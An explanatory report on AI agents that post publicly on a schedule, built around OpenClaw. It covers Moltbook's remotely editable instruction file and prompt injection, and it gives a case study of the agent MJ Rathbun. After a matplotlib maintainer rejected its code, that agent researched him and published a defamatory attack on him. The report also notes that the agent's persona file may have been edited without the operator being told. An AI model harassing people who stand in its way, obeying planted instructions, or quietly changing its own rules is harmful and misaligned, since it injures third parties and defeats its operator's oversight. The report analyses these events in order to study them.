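# AI agents that publish on a schedule: what their operators should disclose, how the agents are stopped, and which rules apply

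## What a scheduled publishing agent is

A scheduled publishing agent is an AI system that runs automatically at set times and decides what to post in public without a person approving each item. Like other AI agents, it is a language model (the sort of program behind ChatGPT or Claude) connected to tools, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, gives it its accounts and can switch it off. The host is the site or service on which it posts. Its public actions are everything it does that outsiders can see or receive, including posts, replies, wiki edits, code submitted to somebody's project and unsolicited email.

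Machines have long acted unattended. Binns (2026), in *OpenClaw and Moltbook*, cites the control systems that have regulated power grids for decades and the trading algorithms of the 1980s. He sees the breadth of current systems as new, because one system now plans, uses tools, carries out the plan and distributes the result.

### Scripts, reply bots and writing assistants

A scheduled script also runs by the clock, but its author sets in advance either the message or the rule that produces it. *Day 3*, an unofficial guide to the agent software OpenClaw, gives a typical example, an hourly command that checks how full a disk is and sends a single line when the figure passes 85%. A reply bot composes new text, but only when someone addresses it. A writing assistant may draft every word, but a human decides whether to publish.

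A scheduled publishing agent posts varying content on a fixed timetable. It posts on its own initiative, meaning that no human asked for or approved the particular item. "On its own initiative" doesn't imply that the software has wishes or intentions.

The operator gave general permission, perhaps for an agent that comments on research, but may never have seen any of its posts. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* describes a feature that allows this kind of general permission. When a scheduled job needs approval to run a command, the run waits for the operator's decision. If the operator answers "Always allow", later runs go ahead without asking, so the operator has approved a kind of action but nobody approves each individual one.

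The same agent can answer questions and also post unprompted, so the label "scheduled publishing" applies to individual outputs as much as to agents. Outsiders usually can't tell from the text alone whether the label fits, because a post the operator dictated may look exactly like one the model chose.

### An invented example

This report uses the following invented example more than once. A hobbyist rents a small server, installs OpenClaw on it and opens accounts for the agent on a social network and on a site where people discuss research papers. Every four hours the agent runs, reads the new papers in one field and takes up to three public actions, which can be posts, replies to other people or comments on a paper. That allows at most 18 public actions a day, or one every 80 minutes on average, and 540 over thirty days. In the first week the hobbyist reads most of what the agent publishes,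 and after that reads less of it.

### One wake-up cycle

OpenClaw is an open-source agent framework, the software that gives a language model a schedule, files and tools. Binns recounts that Peter Steinberger built it alone as a "weekend project" and released it in November 2025. People install it on their own machines and talk to it through apps such as WhatsApp or Discord. The language model is separate, and OpenClaw usually calls it over the internet from a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

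On the hobbyist's server, an OpenClaw program called the Gateway runs continuously and wakes the agent at scheduled times. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the Gateway handles the scheduling, not the model, and a database keeps the schedule through restarts. If the agent has no other work, the model is idle between wake-ups.

The Gateway then has to assemble all the context for the model, which carries nothing over from one call to the next. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a description by a research group at Northeastern University of the agents it runs, lists the files that supply this context. A persona file called SOUL.md sets out the agent's identity, values and writing style. MEMORY.md holds what the agent has kept from earlier sessions, daily logs hold the raw notes, and AGENTS.md is an operating manual, with rules on when to speak and when to stay quiet. In one of Bau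 Lab's two accounts, the Gateway inserts SOUL.md into the context, and in the other the agent opens the file as its first act. Either way, the model has the text before it does anything in public. The scheduled job's prompt supplies the task, in this case to look at new papers and take up to three actions.

The model then calls a tool that fetches the list of new papers, opens a few of them, and perhaps checks the replies to yesterday's posts. All this text, written by strangers, enters the same working context as the operator's instructions. The model might next summarise a paper that it rates highly, write to another paper's author that the statistics look weak, or do nothing. It would be criticising that author without having been told to, and with nobody there to consult. Under what OpenClaw calls the unattended run contract, "no one is present to clarify or approve" on such runs, and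 the final answer must be the finished product, never a plan or a request for input.

To publish, the agent calls the host's API (its interface for programs) with the account's access key, so the host receives the post as coming from a logged-in user. The agent then saves notes on what it did and anything to keep for later runs, and the run ends. The next run starts from those notes at eight o'clock. If the agent misread a paper at four and noted its conclusion, it can reuse the mistake at eight as background knowledge.

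### Cron jobs and heartbeats

A cron job is a task that a computer starts at set times, named after the Unix scheduler cron. OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*, which describes the software as of spring 2026, gives the example of a job that summarizes overnight updates every morning at seven. By default, such a job ran in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier conversations except what was saved in files.

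A heartbeat is a regular wake-up at which the agent reads a list of standing tasks and decides whether to act, whereas a cron job starts a task that somebody scheduled. The spring version of OpenClaw started a heartbeat every 30 minutes, or every hour if the operator had logged in through an Anthropic account. Each heartbeat ran inside the agent's main, continuing conversation. The prompt instructed the model to read a file called HEARTBEAT.md and reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needed attention. If the file was missing, the heartbeat ran anyway and the model decided what to do. The agent could also rewrite the file if the operator asked it to, either directly or in the prompt.

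Older guides are misleading here because the names and the mechanism have since changed. *Day 3* notes that OpenClaw retired HEARTBEAT.md in version 2026.8.1. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that a heartbeat is now an ordinary scheduled job, with its standing instructions in a private note that the agent can update during a run. These jobs are called automations, though the old "cron" command still works, according to OpenClaw's *Automations*. First setup creates and enables one called "Proactive check". It runs every 30 minutes unless the model provider supplies a different interval, waits until the agent is idle, uses the main conversation, and sends its results to the owner's private messages. If an operator deletes it, the next restart does not recreate it.

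The old distinction is now made through each job's settings, but other frameworks still use separate names for the two kinds of run. In Hermes, for example, a heartbeat continues the current conversation, while each cron run starts a new one, according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*.

By default, an OpenClaw agent wakes about 48 times a day and reports only to its owner. It becomes a publishing agent when somebody gives it an account and a task that involves posting from it. The hobbyist did this with a cron job that ran every four hours.

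### Moltbook's remote instructions

In January 2026, thousands of operators sent their agents a link to Moltbook, a new social network where AI agents post and humans watch. On 30 January, its front page showed 32,912 agents and 22,046 comments. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how agents joined. The agent downloaded instruction files from the site and registered an account, and the operator confirmed ownership with a public tweet. Following the instructions, the agent also added an entry to its heartbeat list. If four hours or more had passed since the last check, the agent was to fetch a file from Moltbook's server "and follow it", then note the time.

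An operator who accepted this had approved the file's address rather than its specific contents. Moltbook could change the file at any moment, and every agent with the entry, checking up to six times a day, would pick up the new version at its next check. Willison warned that the site's owner might act against its users or that an intruder might replace the file. Whoever controlled the file could direct many agents at once, each with whatever access its operator had granted, which often included private email. He reported no actual abuse.

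Agents run a related risk whenever they read strangers' text. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that a model will read, hoping the model will follow them. Binns mentions that the researcher Matvey Kukuy demonstrated this by emailing an injection to an OpenClaw agent, which acted on it immediately. Moltbook's file did not have to overcome any resistance the model has to strangers' orders, as an injection does, because obeying the file was already one of the agent's standing tasks. Retiring HEARTBEAT.md doesn't necessarily end the arrangement, because OpenClaw's upgrade tool imports the old file's supported contents into the new job, and these may well include an old Moltbook entry.

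### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats unsupervised work such as posting as a design decision, not something that comes automatically with a capable model. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and sorts agents into five levels by the role that remains for the user. At the lowest level the user is an "operator", who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. This report uses "operator" in nearly the opposite sense, for someone who may be absent while the agent works. At the next level, a "collaborator" shares the work and can take over at any point. A "consultant" gives feedback and direction when the agent asks. The two highest levels are "approver" and "observer".

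The hobbyist is an observer. If the hobbyist adds a review gate, a point at which a human must approve an item before the agent publishes it, the hobbyist becomes an approver. The agent then no longer counts as a scheduled publishing agent, even though its model, tools and timetable are the same.

The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on the tools available. In its example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. A publishing agent can come close to this, with one tool for reading papers and one for posting. Having few tools is weak evidence that an agent needs little supervision, since a single posting tool is enough to reach strangers.

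### Who can see what, and who can switch off what

Besides the operator and the host, three parties matter: the framework's author, the model provider, and the people the agent addresses or writes about. The parties' positions are roughly as follows when the agent runs on the operator's own server.

| Party | Can see | Can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The files, the run history, the prompts and every post | The job, the Gateway, the accounts |
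| Framework author | The public code and what users report | Nothing in a copy that is already running |
| Model provider | Each prompt and each answer, under a customer account | That customer's access to its models |
| Host | The account, its posts and its traffic on that one site | The account and its posts there |
| People addressed or written about | The posts and the public profile | Nothing, though they can block or complain |

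A model provider may not be able to stop an agent by cutting off the operator's access. The operator can give an OpenClaw job a list of fallback models from other companies, or use a model that runs on the operator's own hardware, in which case no provider sees the agent's activity. The spring version of OpenClaw classed a rejected access key as a permanent error, but it kept recurring jobs enabled after any error and retried them after pauses that grew to an hour. The current scheduler disables a job after repeated errors.

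The framework author has more influence than the table shows, because he sets the defaults and writes the upgrades. When OpenClaw turned heartbeats into ordinary jobs, it dropped the check that had suppressed duplicate messages. Migrated jobs can now deliver the same update repeatedly, and the operator learns of this from a note that appears once. In January 2026, Moltbook both hosted the posts and supplied some of the agents' instructions.

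### Why the schedule matters

A scheduled agent keeps running while its operator sleeps, whereas a chatbot stops when its user closes the window. The agent doesn't have to run on the operator's laptop either. Bau Lab put its agents on rented cloud machines, and Willison describes people buying Mac Minis just to run OpenClaw. OpenClaw's automatic shutdown responds to errors, but the scheduler counts a run as a success if it publishes on time to the right account, even when the post makes a false claim about a named researcher. An agent may also remove a job that is no longer needed, but a job that covers new papers has no natural end because new papers keep appearing.

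Somebody has to notice a problem before they can stop the agent. According to the introduction on Bau Lab's page, which the agent or a collaborator wrote, one of the lab's agents, Mira, began by emailing everyone in the lab until people told it to stop. Those people knew whose agent it was. If the hobbyist goes away for two weeks, they may return to as many as 252 public actions. If the hobbyist loses interest, the agent keeps running for as long as a bank card pays for the server and the model, unless its permission to act was set to expire. If the operator is anonymous, as with the agent known as MJ Rathbun, the people it writes about may have nobody to contact.

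## An agent left running by an anonymous operator

MJ Rathbun was an OpenClaw agent that submitted code in February 2026 to matplotlib, an open-source Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteer maintainers who review proposed changes and decide which to accept, rejected the code, and the agent then published an attack on him by name. The fullest account is Shambaugh's own, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four blog posts written as events unfolded. Readers can check much of it because the agent worked on GitHub, a public site where projects keep their code and discuss changes. The operator's side comes from an anonymous statement.

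### The pull request and the attack

On 10 February the account crabby-rathbun opened a pull request, a proposal to change a project's code. Longterm Wiki's copy of the page, *PR #31132*, shows that the proposal replaced one numerical function with a faster equivalent in places where the agent judged this safe. It listed a drop in running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds (36%) in one test and a 24% drop in another. These timings came from the project's description of the task. Shambaugh had found the improvement, run the benchmarks and written that description himself, which took him longer than making the change would have.

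Matplotlib sets aside some easy tasks so that new programmers can learn how to contribute. It also requires that a human who can show they understand any new code be involved in submitting it. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a copy of the first post in the series, explains this rule as a response to a surge of low-quality contributions made with coding agents. Shambaugh closed the pull request. In a comment reproduced by the blogger DeepakNess, he pointed out that the contributor's own website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that the task was "intended for human contributors". The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine, so they wouldn't have merged the change from anyone.

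About half an hour after the closure, the agent commented on the same page with a link to a new post on its blog, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The comment ended, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The post, about 1,100 words long, described Shambaugh as insecure, afraid of competition and protective of his territory, and called the rejection discrimination. Shambaugh said it also presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet to argue that he was "better than this".

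The agent then published an account of its steps, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), which lists under the heading "Research the target" the commands that fetched Shambaugh's profile and past contributions. The agent found at least seven of his performance improvements that matplotlib had accepted. It accused him of hypocrisy because one of these, a 25% gain, was accepted while "my 36% speedup" was not, although the 36% was Shambaugh's own measurement. It wrote and uploaded the attack, linked to it in a comment on the pull request, then deleted and reposted the comment because the link was wrong. The lessons it listed included "Research is weaponizable", and its next steps included monitoring whether Shambaugh responded.

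This is fairly good evidence of what the agent did, since GitHub's records can confirm many of the steps. It is poor evidence of why the agent did it, because a model's later explanation of its behaviour is also generated text, and the post leaves out whether the operator had sent any messages.

The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. From impression rather than a count, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked its blog directly. He also worried that, while a person who found the attack through a search might ask him about it, another AI agent might not. jmason.ie (2026), a blog whose author at first found the affair funny, highlighted this concern.

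The news site Ars Technica soon covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It later retracted the article and admitted that AI had generated the quotations. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI scrapers, and he guessed that a chatbot had made up the quotations when it couldn't open the page.

### The 59-hour record

Shambaugh asked for help analysing the account's activity, and Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet showing how to extract it from public GitHub data. Shambaugh used the method to assemble a fuller dataset, which he published for download. It showed the account working at regular intervals, day and night, for a continuous 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came about eight hours into that period, which also included the pull request and the apology.

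No one person works by hand at regular intervals for 59 hours, so the record is strong evidence that software was running the account. It is much weaker evidence about who chose the target, because GitHub's public data include submissions and comments but not an operator's private instructions to an agent. The record would look the same whether or not the operator had sent the agent a single message during those first eight hours.

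Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which might have given clues about the operator's habits. He thought the pattern mostly reflected when American users were awake, because the agent was often replying to people.

### The operator's statement

The operator came forward about six days after the attack, in a post on the agent's blog. Feedbagel's *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun* quotes the post's opening, which includes "I'm not going to tell you who I am." The post's appearance on the agent's blog is good evidence that its author had access to the agent's accounts. Everything below about the set-up depends on the author's honesty.

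The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh reports that the agent had its own accounts and ran on a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the operator's files and personal data. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The sandbox did not protect the people it dealt with, because the agent could still reach them through GitHub and its blog.

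The operator told the agent to create and manage its own cron-style reminders for almost everything, including checking for mentions on GitHub, finding projects, writing and submitting code, and responding to issues. The operator also told it to set up a website and blog frequently about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. Because the operator monitored the agent through a public blog, they would normally learn what it had written no sooner than anyone else.

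The operator's messages were usually five to ten words long, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". If this is accurate, the agent was already bringing some decisions to the operator, who told it to stop asking.

The operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh and denied reading the post before it went up. Between those two denials, the published text reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that a "not" is missing, but without it the sentence is an admission that the operator directed the agent. The operator also claimed not to know why the agent had written the post.

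When the agent reported negative reactions to its comment on the pull request, the operator replied only that it "should act more professional". So the operator, by their own account, knew something had gone wrong, yet the agent ran for six days after the attack. The operator didn't explain why in the statement. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

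### The persona file

The operator also released the agent's persona file, SOUL.md. It opened: "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" It instructed the agent to have strong opinions, swear when appropriate and support free speech. Under "Don't stand down", it told the agent not to let humans or other AIs bully or intimidate it. A section called "The Only Real Rule" prohibited being "an asshole" and leaking private material, and declared everything else "fair game".

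The last line was "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it." OpenClaw's default persona file contained the same invitation, so the operator may have just left it in. Another line was an instruction to tell the user about any change. But the operator said they didn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had been added or changed. Either the agent edited the file without reporting it, the operator missed the reports, or the operator wrote the lines and preferred not to say so.

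Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. He quotes another writer, Theahura, who called it "a very tame configuration". The file contained a rule that the attack fairly plainly broke, which suggests that a rule in a persona file is a weak control when the same file encourages the agent to be combative.

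The agent published a near-identical copy of the file, without the last several lines, in its own post. Shambaugh counts the match as evidence that the file is genuine. This evidence is modest because the operator had access to the blog where both copies appeared.

### Three explanations

In his fourth post, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent carried out the attack on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. He was himself affected by the attack, and he gives no formula for these estimates.

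He uses "acting on its own" to mean that the operator didn't instruct, review or approve the post. He cites the 59 hours of activity and the blog and posting tools that already existed. The agent also researched him and wrote posts of about a thousand words in quick succession, faster than a person could have by hand, and the posts had obvious factual errors. The operator's writing had spelling mistakes and wandered more than the agent's. The operator's apostrophes were also curly, as if from a word processor, while the agent's were straight.

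Most of this evidence shows that a language model wrote the text, but it hardly counts against the possibility that a human typed one line telling the agent to hit back. The evidence against that possibility is weaker. It consists of the operator's denial, the agent's comments that corrective guidance came only afterwards, and some inferences about motive. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a trolling campaign, and nobody had much reason to expect the post to go viral.

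The attack stayed up after the apology, which Shambaugh also takes as a sign that no operator was present. This seems like weak evidence, because the operator described answering the agent's reports of the backlash.

Within the scenario he rates at 75%, Shambaugh considers two histories of the persona file, without giving separate odds. In one, the operator wrote it more or less as published, and the attack was a foreseeable result of carelessness. Misspelled lines such as "Your a scientific programming God!" support this, as does the operator's reason to play down their own part. In the other, the agent rewrote the file bit by bit until its tone became combative. Many lines read like AI text, and the operator said that the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, where it could have absorbed other agents' posts. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator supplied some lines, the agent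 added others, and the operator later found the reaction too interesting to end the experiment.

The case for a directed attack starts from the operator's anonymity, since the statement and the persona file could both be invented. The operator could also have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours, and waiting six days to come forward doesn't look like remorse over an accident. Somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading on the forum Hacker News, so profit may have been a motive, though Shambaugh thinks it was more likely created by unconnected opportunists.

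Some of his readers put more weight on this explanation. One commenter found the attack too different in tone from the rest of the blog and suspected that the operator was playing a character and took the rejection personally. Another disputed his argument that ChatGPT or Claude would refuse to write such a piece through their websites, saying that a person who wanted one would have asked for an emotional response to discrimination, not for a hit piece. The second objection is good because a model's willingness to write the post is little evidence of who proposed it.

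The remaining 5% covers the possibility that a person wrote the post unaided or prompted a chatbot by hand. In support of this possibility, Shambaugh notes that no attack of this type had happened before. He also cites an early Tsinghua University study which estimated that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from humans posing as bots, though he wasn't sure what kind of human involvement that figure included. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* went further, arguing that the information then online gave no way of knowing whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent. The record of round-the-clock activity makes a wholly manual hoax hard to believe, but a person could still have stepped in at particular moments.

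Shambaugh argues that whether the operator wanted the attack changes little for the public, because either an agent attacked a person who stood in its way or somebody now has an easy-to-use tool for harassment. That is reasonable from the target's point of view, but the answer matters more to anyone choosing a remedy. A review gate would probably have caught an attack that the operator never wanted, but an operator who wanted it would have approved it.

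### Three failures

Nobody could find the operator. The agent's website disclosed that it was an OpenClaw agent, but neither the site nor the GitHub account led to a person. Shambaugh had to ask OpenClaw users in general to check whether the agent was theirs and, if it was, to prove it by posting a unique key from one of its accounts. The operator's eventual statement gave him someone to address but did not include a name. He found a few clues to the operator's location and background but withheld them because he didn't want a witch hunt. Anyone trying to establish legal fault would have had the same difficulty identifying the operator.

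Nobody except the operator could end the run. Closing the pull request stopped one proposal, and the agent moved on to other projects. GitHub could have suspended the account, which would have cut off the agent's main outlet but left the program running on the operator's machine. A model provider could have refused service, but the operator had others to switch to. Readers of Shambaugh's blog reported that people had filled the agent's pages with prompt injections and text meant to make Anthropic's models refuse to continue. The agent was still submitting code around then. Its GitHub activity ended only after the operator came forward. Shambaugh, who had asked the operator to shut the agent down, asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record.

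The operator released no private records that could settle who decided what. The useful records would be the messages sent to the agent before the attack, the text the model received when it found the rejection, and the dated edits to SOUL.md. Shambaugh had asked for that file's history, and the operator supplied one version. *Incident 1373* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, still has "allegedly" in its title and lists the underlying model as unknown. Because the operator rotated providers, even a company willing to search its logs might have only part of the exchange.

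## What an operator should disclose

Visitors to MJ Rathbun's website could learn that MJ Rathbun was an AI agent, but not whom to ask to take down the attack it had published. An operator deciding what to disclose can start by considering what each disclosure would let a reader do.

### What each disclosure lets a reader do

The most basic disclosure is that software runs the account. A researcher whose paper an agent has criticised might write only two lines in reply if they knew it was a program, instead of the careful page they would write to a person. Readers also need to know this to understand why an account replies at three in the morning and seems able to continue an argument indefinitely.

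If an operator names who is responsible for an agent, a reader wronged by it has someone to contact. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that agents should identify their purpose and their "authorizing principals", the people on whose behalf they act. They are discussing agents that search, buy and negotiate for a user, and they want platforms in return to disclose how they treat agents. The case for disclosure seems at least as strong for an agent that publishes, because the people it writes about never chose to deal with it. Whether the operator must give a legal name is a separate question.

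Stating an agent's purpose helps readers notice when the agent departs from it. If the profile describes an agent that comments on research papers, readers can recognize a post about an author's private life as a fault and report it. Operators should say that an agent "cannot" do something only when it lacks the means, as when an agent without an email account cannot send email. An agent whose persona file forbids insults can still write one, as MJ Rathbun did, so the accurate wording for that kind of rule is "has instructions not to".

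An operator should state whether they are an approver or an observer, in the terms of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. An observer should also state roughly how much they read after publication. "A human oversees this account" is too vague, since it could describe someone who approves every post or someone who looks in once a month. Readers who know that no human saw a post before publication have a reason to open the paper it discusses before repeating a claim about it.

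If an operator publishes the agent's schedule and channels, outsiders can notice some faults. For example, if the published limit is three actions per run, anyone who counts five in one run knows that something has broken. A list of the agent's accounts also helps people spot impostors, because an unlisted account under the same name on another network is either fake or one the operator left out.

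The names of the model and framework matter less to most readers, but they help people report abuse to the model provider and help security researchers who find a flaw in the framework warn the people running it. This information can go out of date quickly, because the operator may change models or the job may fall back on another company's model.

People may use a contact address to get a false statement corrected, to ask that the agent leave them alone in future, or to argue that the operator should shut it down. The operator should also state how soon a person will answer, because the agent keeps running in the meantime. Suppose the hobbyist promises a reply within one business day and a researcher complains on Friday evening. If the answer comes on Monday evening, the agent will have run 18 more times and may have taken 54 more public actions.

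Readers benefit from knowing who can stop the agent and how quickly, though the operator doesn't need to publish the command itself. A dated list of past incidents and changes to the agent's instructions lets readers see whether a problem is new and whether it began when the instructions changed.

### "AI-generated", "automated" and "acting without approval"

"AI-generated" describes where the text came from, "automated" describes what triggers the posting, and "acting without approval" means that no human agreed to the particular item. In ordinary cases, one of these terms can apply without the others, though people often use them interchangeably.

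| Case | A model wrote it | Software posted it on a schedule | Nobody approved the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script that sends an hourly disk warning | No | Yes | Yes |
| A person who pastes a chatbot's draft into a post | Yes | No | No |
| The hobbyist's agent with a review gate | Yes | Yes | No |
| The hobbyist's agent as it runs now | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A bare "AI-generated" label leaves unclear whether a human reviewed the post, which probably affects how readers judge it. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which people rated headlines with that label as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The study's researchers thought participants took the label to mean that no human had supervised the work. An operator who reviews every item can therefore lose credibility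 by using the bare label. An operator who reviews nothing leaves readers to guess, and could instead write, "An AI agent wrote and posted this. No human approved it."

### Profiles, labels and machine-readable marks

An agent's profile has room for the full disclosure statement, and the operator can keep it current in one place. But someone who sees the agent's comment in a screenshot, a search result or another person's quotation may never open the profile.

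A label on each item is more likely to stay with the item when it is shared, but it has room for only a few words and the host controls how it looks. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, examined the AI labels on images and videos on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026. Instagram and YouTube placed some labels only in the post's description, one or two clicks away. An operator who posts text can avoid this by writing the disclosure into the post, but someone who quotes a single sentence will still leave it out.

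Machine-readable disclosure is information meant for software, such as metadata in an image file, an invisible watermark or a flag on an account. It lets a host label material automatically and lets other programs treat that material with caution. It is also the only form of disclosure designed for other AI agents, which Shambaugh feared might accept the attack on him without question.

These marks often get lost. Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools, and 15 of the files carried detectable signals of their origin. A day after upload, 36 of 59 posts (61%) across the four platforms had an automatic AI label, from 41% on X to 82% on Instagram. When the researchers downloaded the posts again, most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own tools can detect. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025)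 says that people can remove, degrade or forge such signals with fairly simple methods. Text probably loses its marks more easily, because anyone can copy the words without the file.

An operator needs to include a short, plain disclosure in each post, a link to a fuller statement, and a machine-readable flag where the host supports one. Article 50 of the EU AI Act and some hosts' own rules, such as X's rules for automated profiles, make some of this compulsory.

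### What operators disclose now

The most systematic evidence covers commercial products, not the people who run agents on them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues chose them from 95 candidates. Each had to be a general-purpose product, be able to act with little oversight, and have either a large public following or a major developer. Twelve were chat applications, five worked through a web browser, and 13 were platforms on which businesses build agents.

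Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers. They didn't test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and 23% replied, though only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

| What the researchers found | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
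| Support for watermarks on the media it generates | 3 |
| Stable identifiers that let websites recognise its traffic | 7 |
| Browser identification that imitates Chrome | 6 |
| A documented way to pause or stop it | 20 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |

Of the 240 fields on safety, 135 were empty. One product, ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests cryptographically so that websites could check that they came from it. A signature is much harder to fake than a line of text, but it identifies the product and not the customer who sent the request. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says there are no established standards for how agents should behave on the web.

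The 21 agents without documented disclosure don't necessarily pass for human. An empty field means that the researchers found no public document, and the business platforms generally leave disclosure to their customers, some of whom may do it well. The Index doesn't show how hobbyists behave, and OpenClaw isn't among its 30 agents. Judging by the Index, though, an operator who wants to disclose will probably have to write the statement without much help from the product. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* also describes a chain from model provider to agent builder to deployment in which no single party is clearly responsible, so if the operator stays silent, a reader may be unable to identify anyone responsible for the agent.

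Anthropic publishes essays by its retired model Claude Opus 3 in a newsletter called Claude's Corner. Before retiring the model on 5 January 2026, Anthropic held what it calls a retirement interview, in which the model expressed interest in sharing its writing outside conversations with users. The company suggested a blog. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the essays would appear weekly for at least three months, and staff would review each one and post it by hand, without editing it and with "a high bar for vetoing any content". The model does not speak for Anthropic, and the company doesn't necessarily endorse its views.

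Claude's Corner publishes AI-written essays on a schedule, but it is not a scheduled publishing agent in this report's sense because a human must act before anything appears. An "AI-generated" label would be accurate but would omit the human review. Anthropic's announcement clearly states who is responsible and what the review involves, but gives less detail about how each essay was produced. The company planned to vary the prompts and sometimes give the model earlier essays or news to read, but it did not promise to publish the prompt for each essay or to report vetoes. The announcement also lists no address for corrections, which matters less for reflective essays than it would for comments on named researchers.

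ForgingApps, a small operator, has published a fuller statement. Its *AI Operations Disclosure*, last updated on 3 May 2026, covers two agents that deal with the public. One drafts and schedules posts for a Facebook page and answers comments and private messages there, and the other handles customers' messages in a demonstration shop. For each agent, the page lists the model (MiniMax-M2.7, fixed at one version until the operator approves a change), the data the agent can access and what it cannot do. People can email to opt out of replies on Facebook, and the operator promises to respond within one business day. A single command pauses an agent and cancels its scheduled actions, but only those not yet published.

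Readers can't tell from the operator's page whether anyone approves the Facebook posts. The phrase "drafts and schedules" could describe an agent with or without an approval step, and elsewhere the operator describes the agents as running autonomously. The page has no posting times or list of incidents, and the operator promises to keep the audit logs "long enough" without giving a period. Outsiders also can't check the controls. The page is still evidence that a very small business can cover most of the list in a few hundred words.

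### Do labels make readers dismiss sound work?

An operator might object that honest labels will drive readers away from good work, and there is evidence for this. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments (the researchers fixed their plans in advance) with more than 3,000 participants. Disclosing the use of AI lowered trust whether or not participants already suspected it. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged less with labelled content, which gives operators a motive not to disclose their use of AI.

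Prajod and colleagues tested whether the amount of detail in a disclosure matters. They recruited 40 people in the Netherlands to read short news articles that ChatGPT had lightly edited or largely written. Everyone first read articles with no disclosure. One group then read articles with a one-line notice, and the other read articles with a paragraph-long notice that included a description of what the AI had done, a statement that humans had reviewed the article and an address for reporting errors. Although the instructions told participants to read the notices, six missed or did not read one, so the researchers analysed only the other 34.

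| Measure | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Source checks per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Readers who would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The one-line notice did little harm, but the detailed one lowered trust in lifestyle articles and seems to have discouraged people from subscribing. The subscription figures are uncertain because each group had about 17 people, and the overall fall from 50% to 28% narrowly missed statistical significance. The articles without a notice always came first, so tiredness or boredom could account for some of the change, though the one-line group read the articles in the same order and changed much less.

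Other experiments found no penalty for labelling text as AI-written. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a story of about 200 words that was labelled human-written, labelled AI-written or had no author line. The labels had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality, although readers assumed that the "human" stories had taken far longer to write. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which messages about public policies moved participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw an AI or human label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, judgements of accuracy or willingness to share the messages.

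The objection has some force, but the penalty for disclosure seems to depend on the setting. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, in which an AI label reduced trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. A site where people and agents both discuss papers is also a mixture, so the penalty may apply to the hobbyist.

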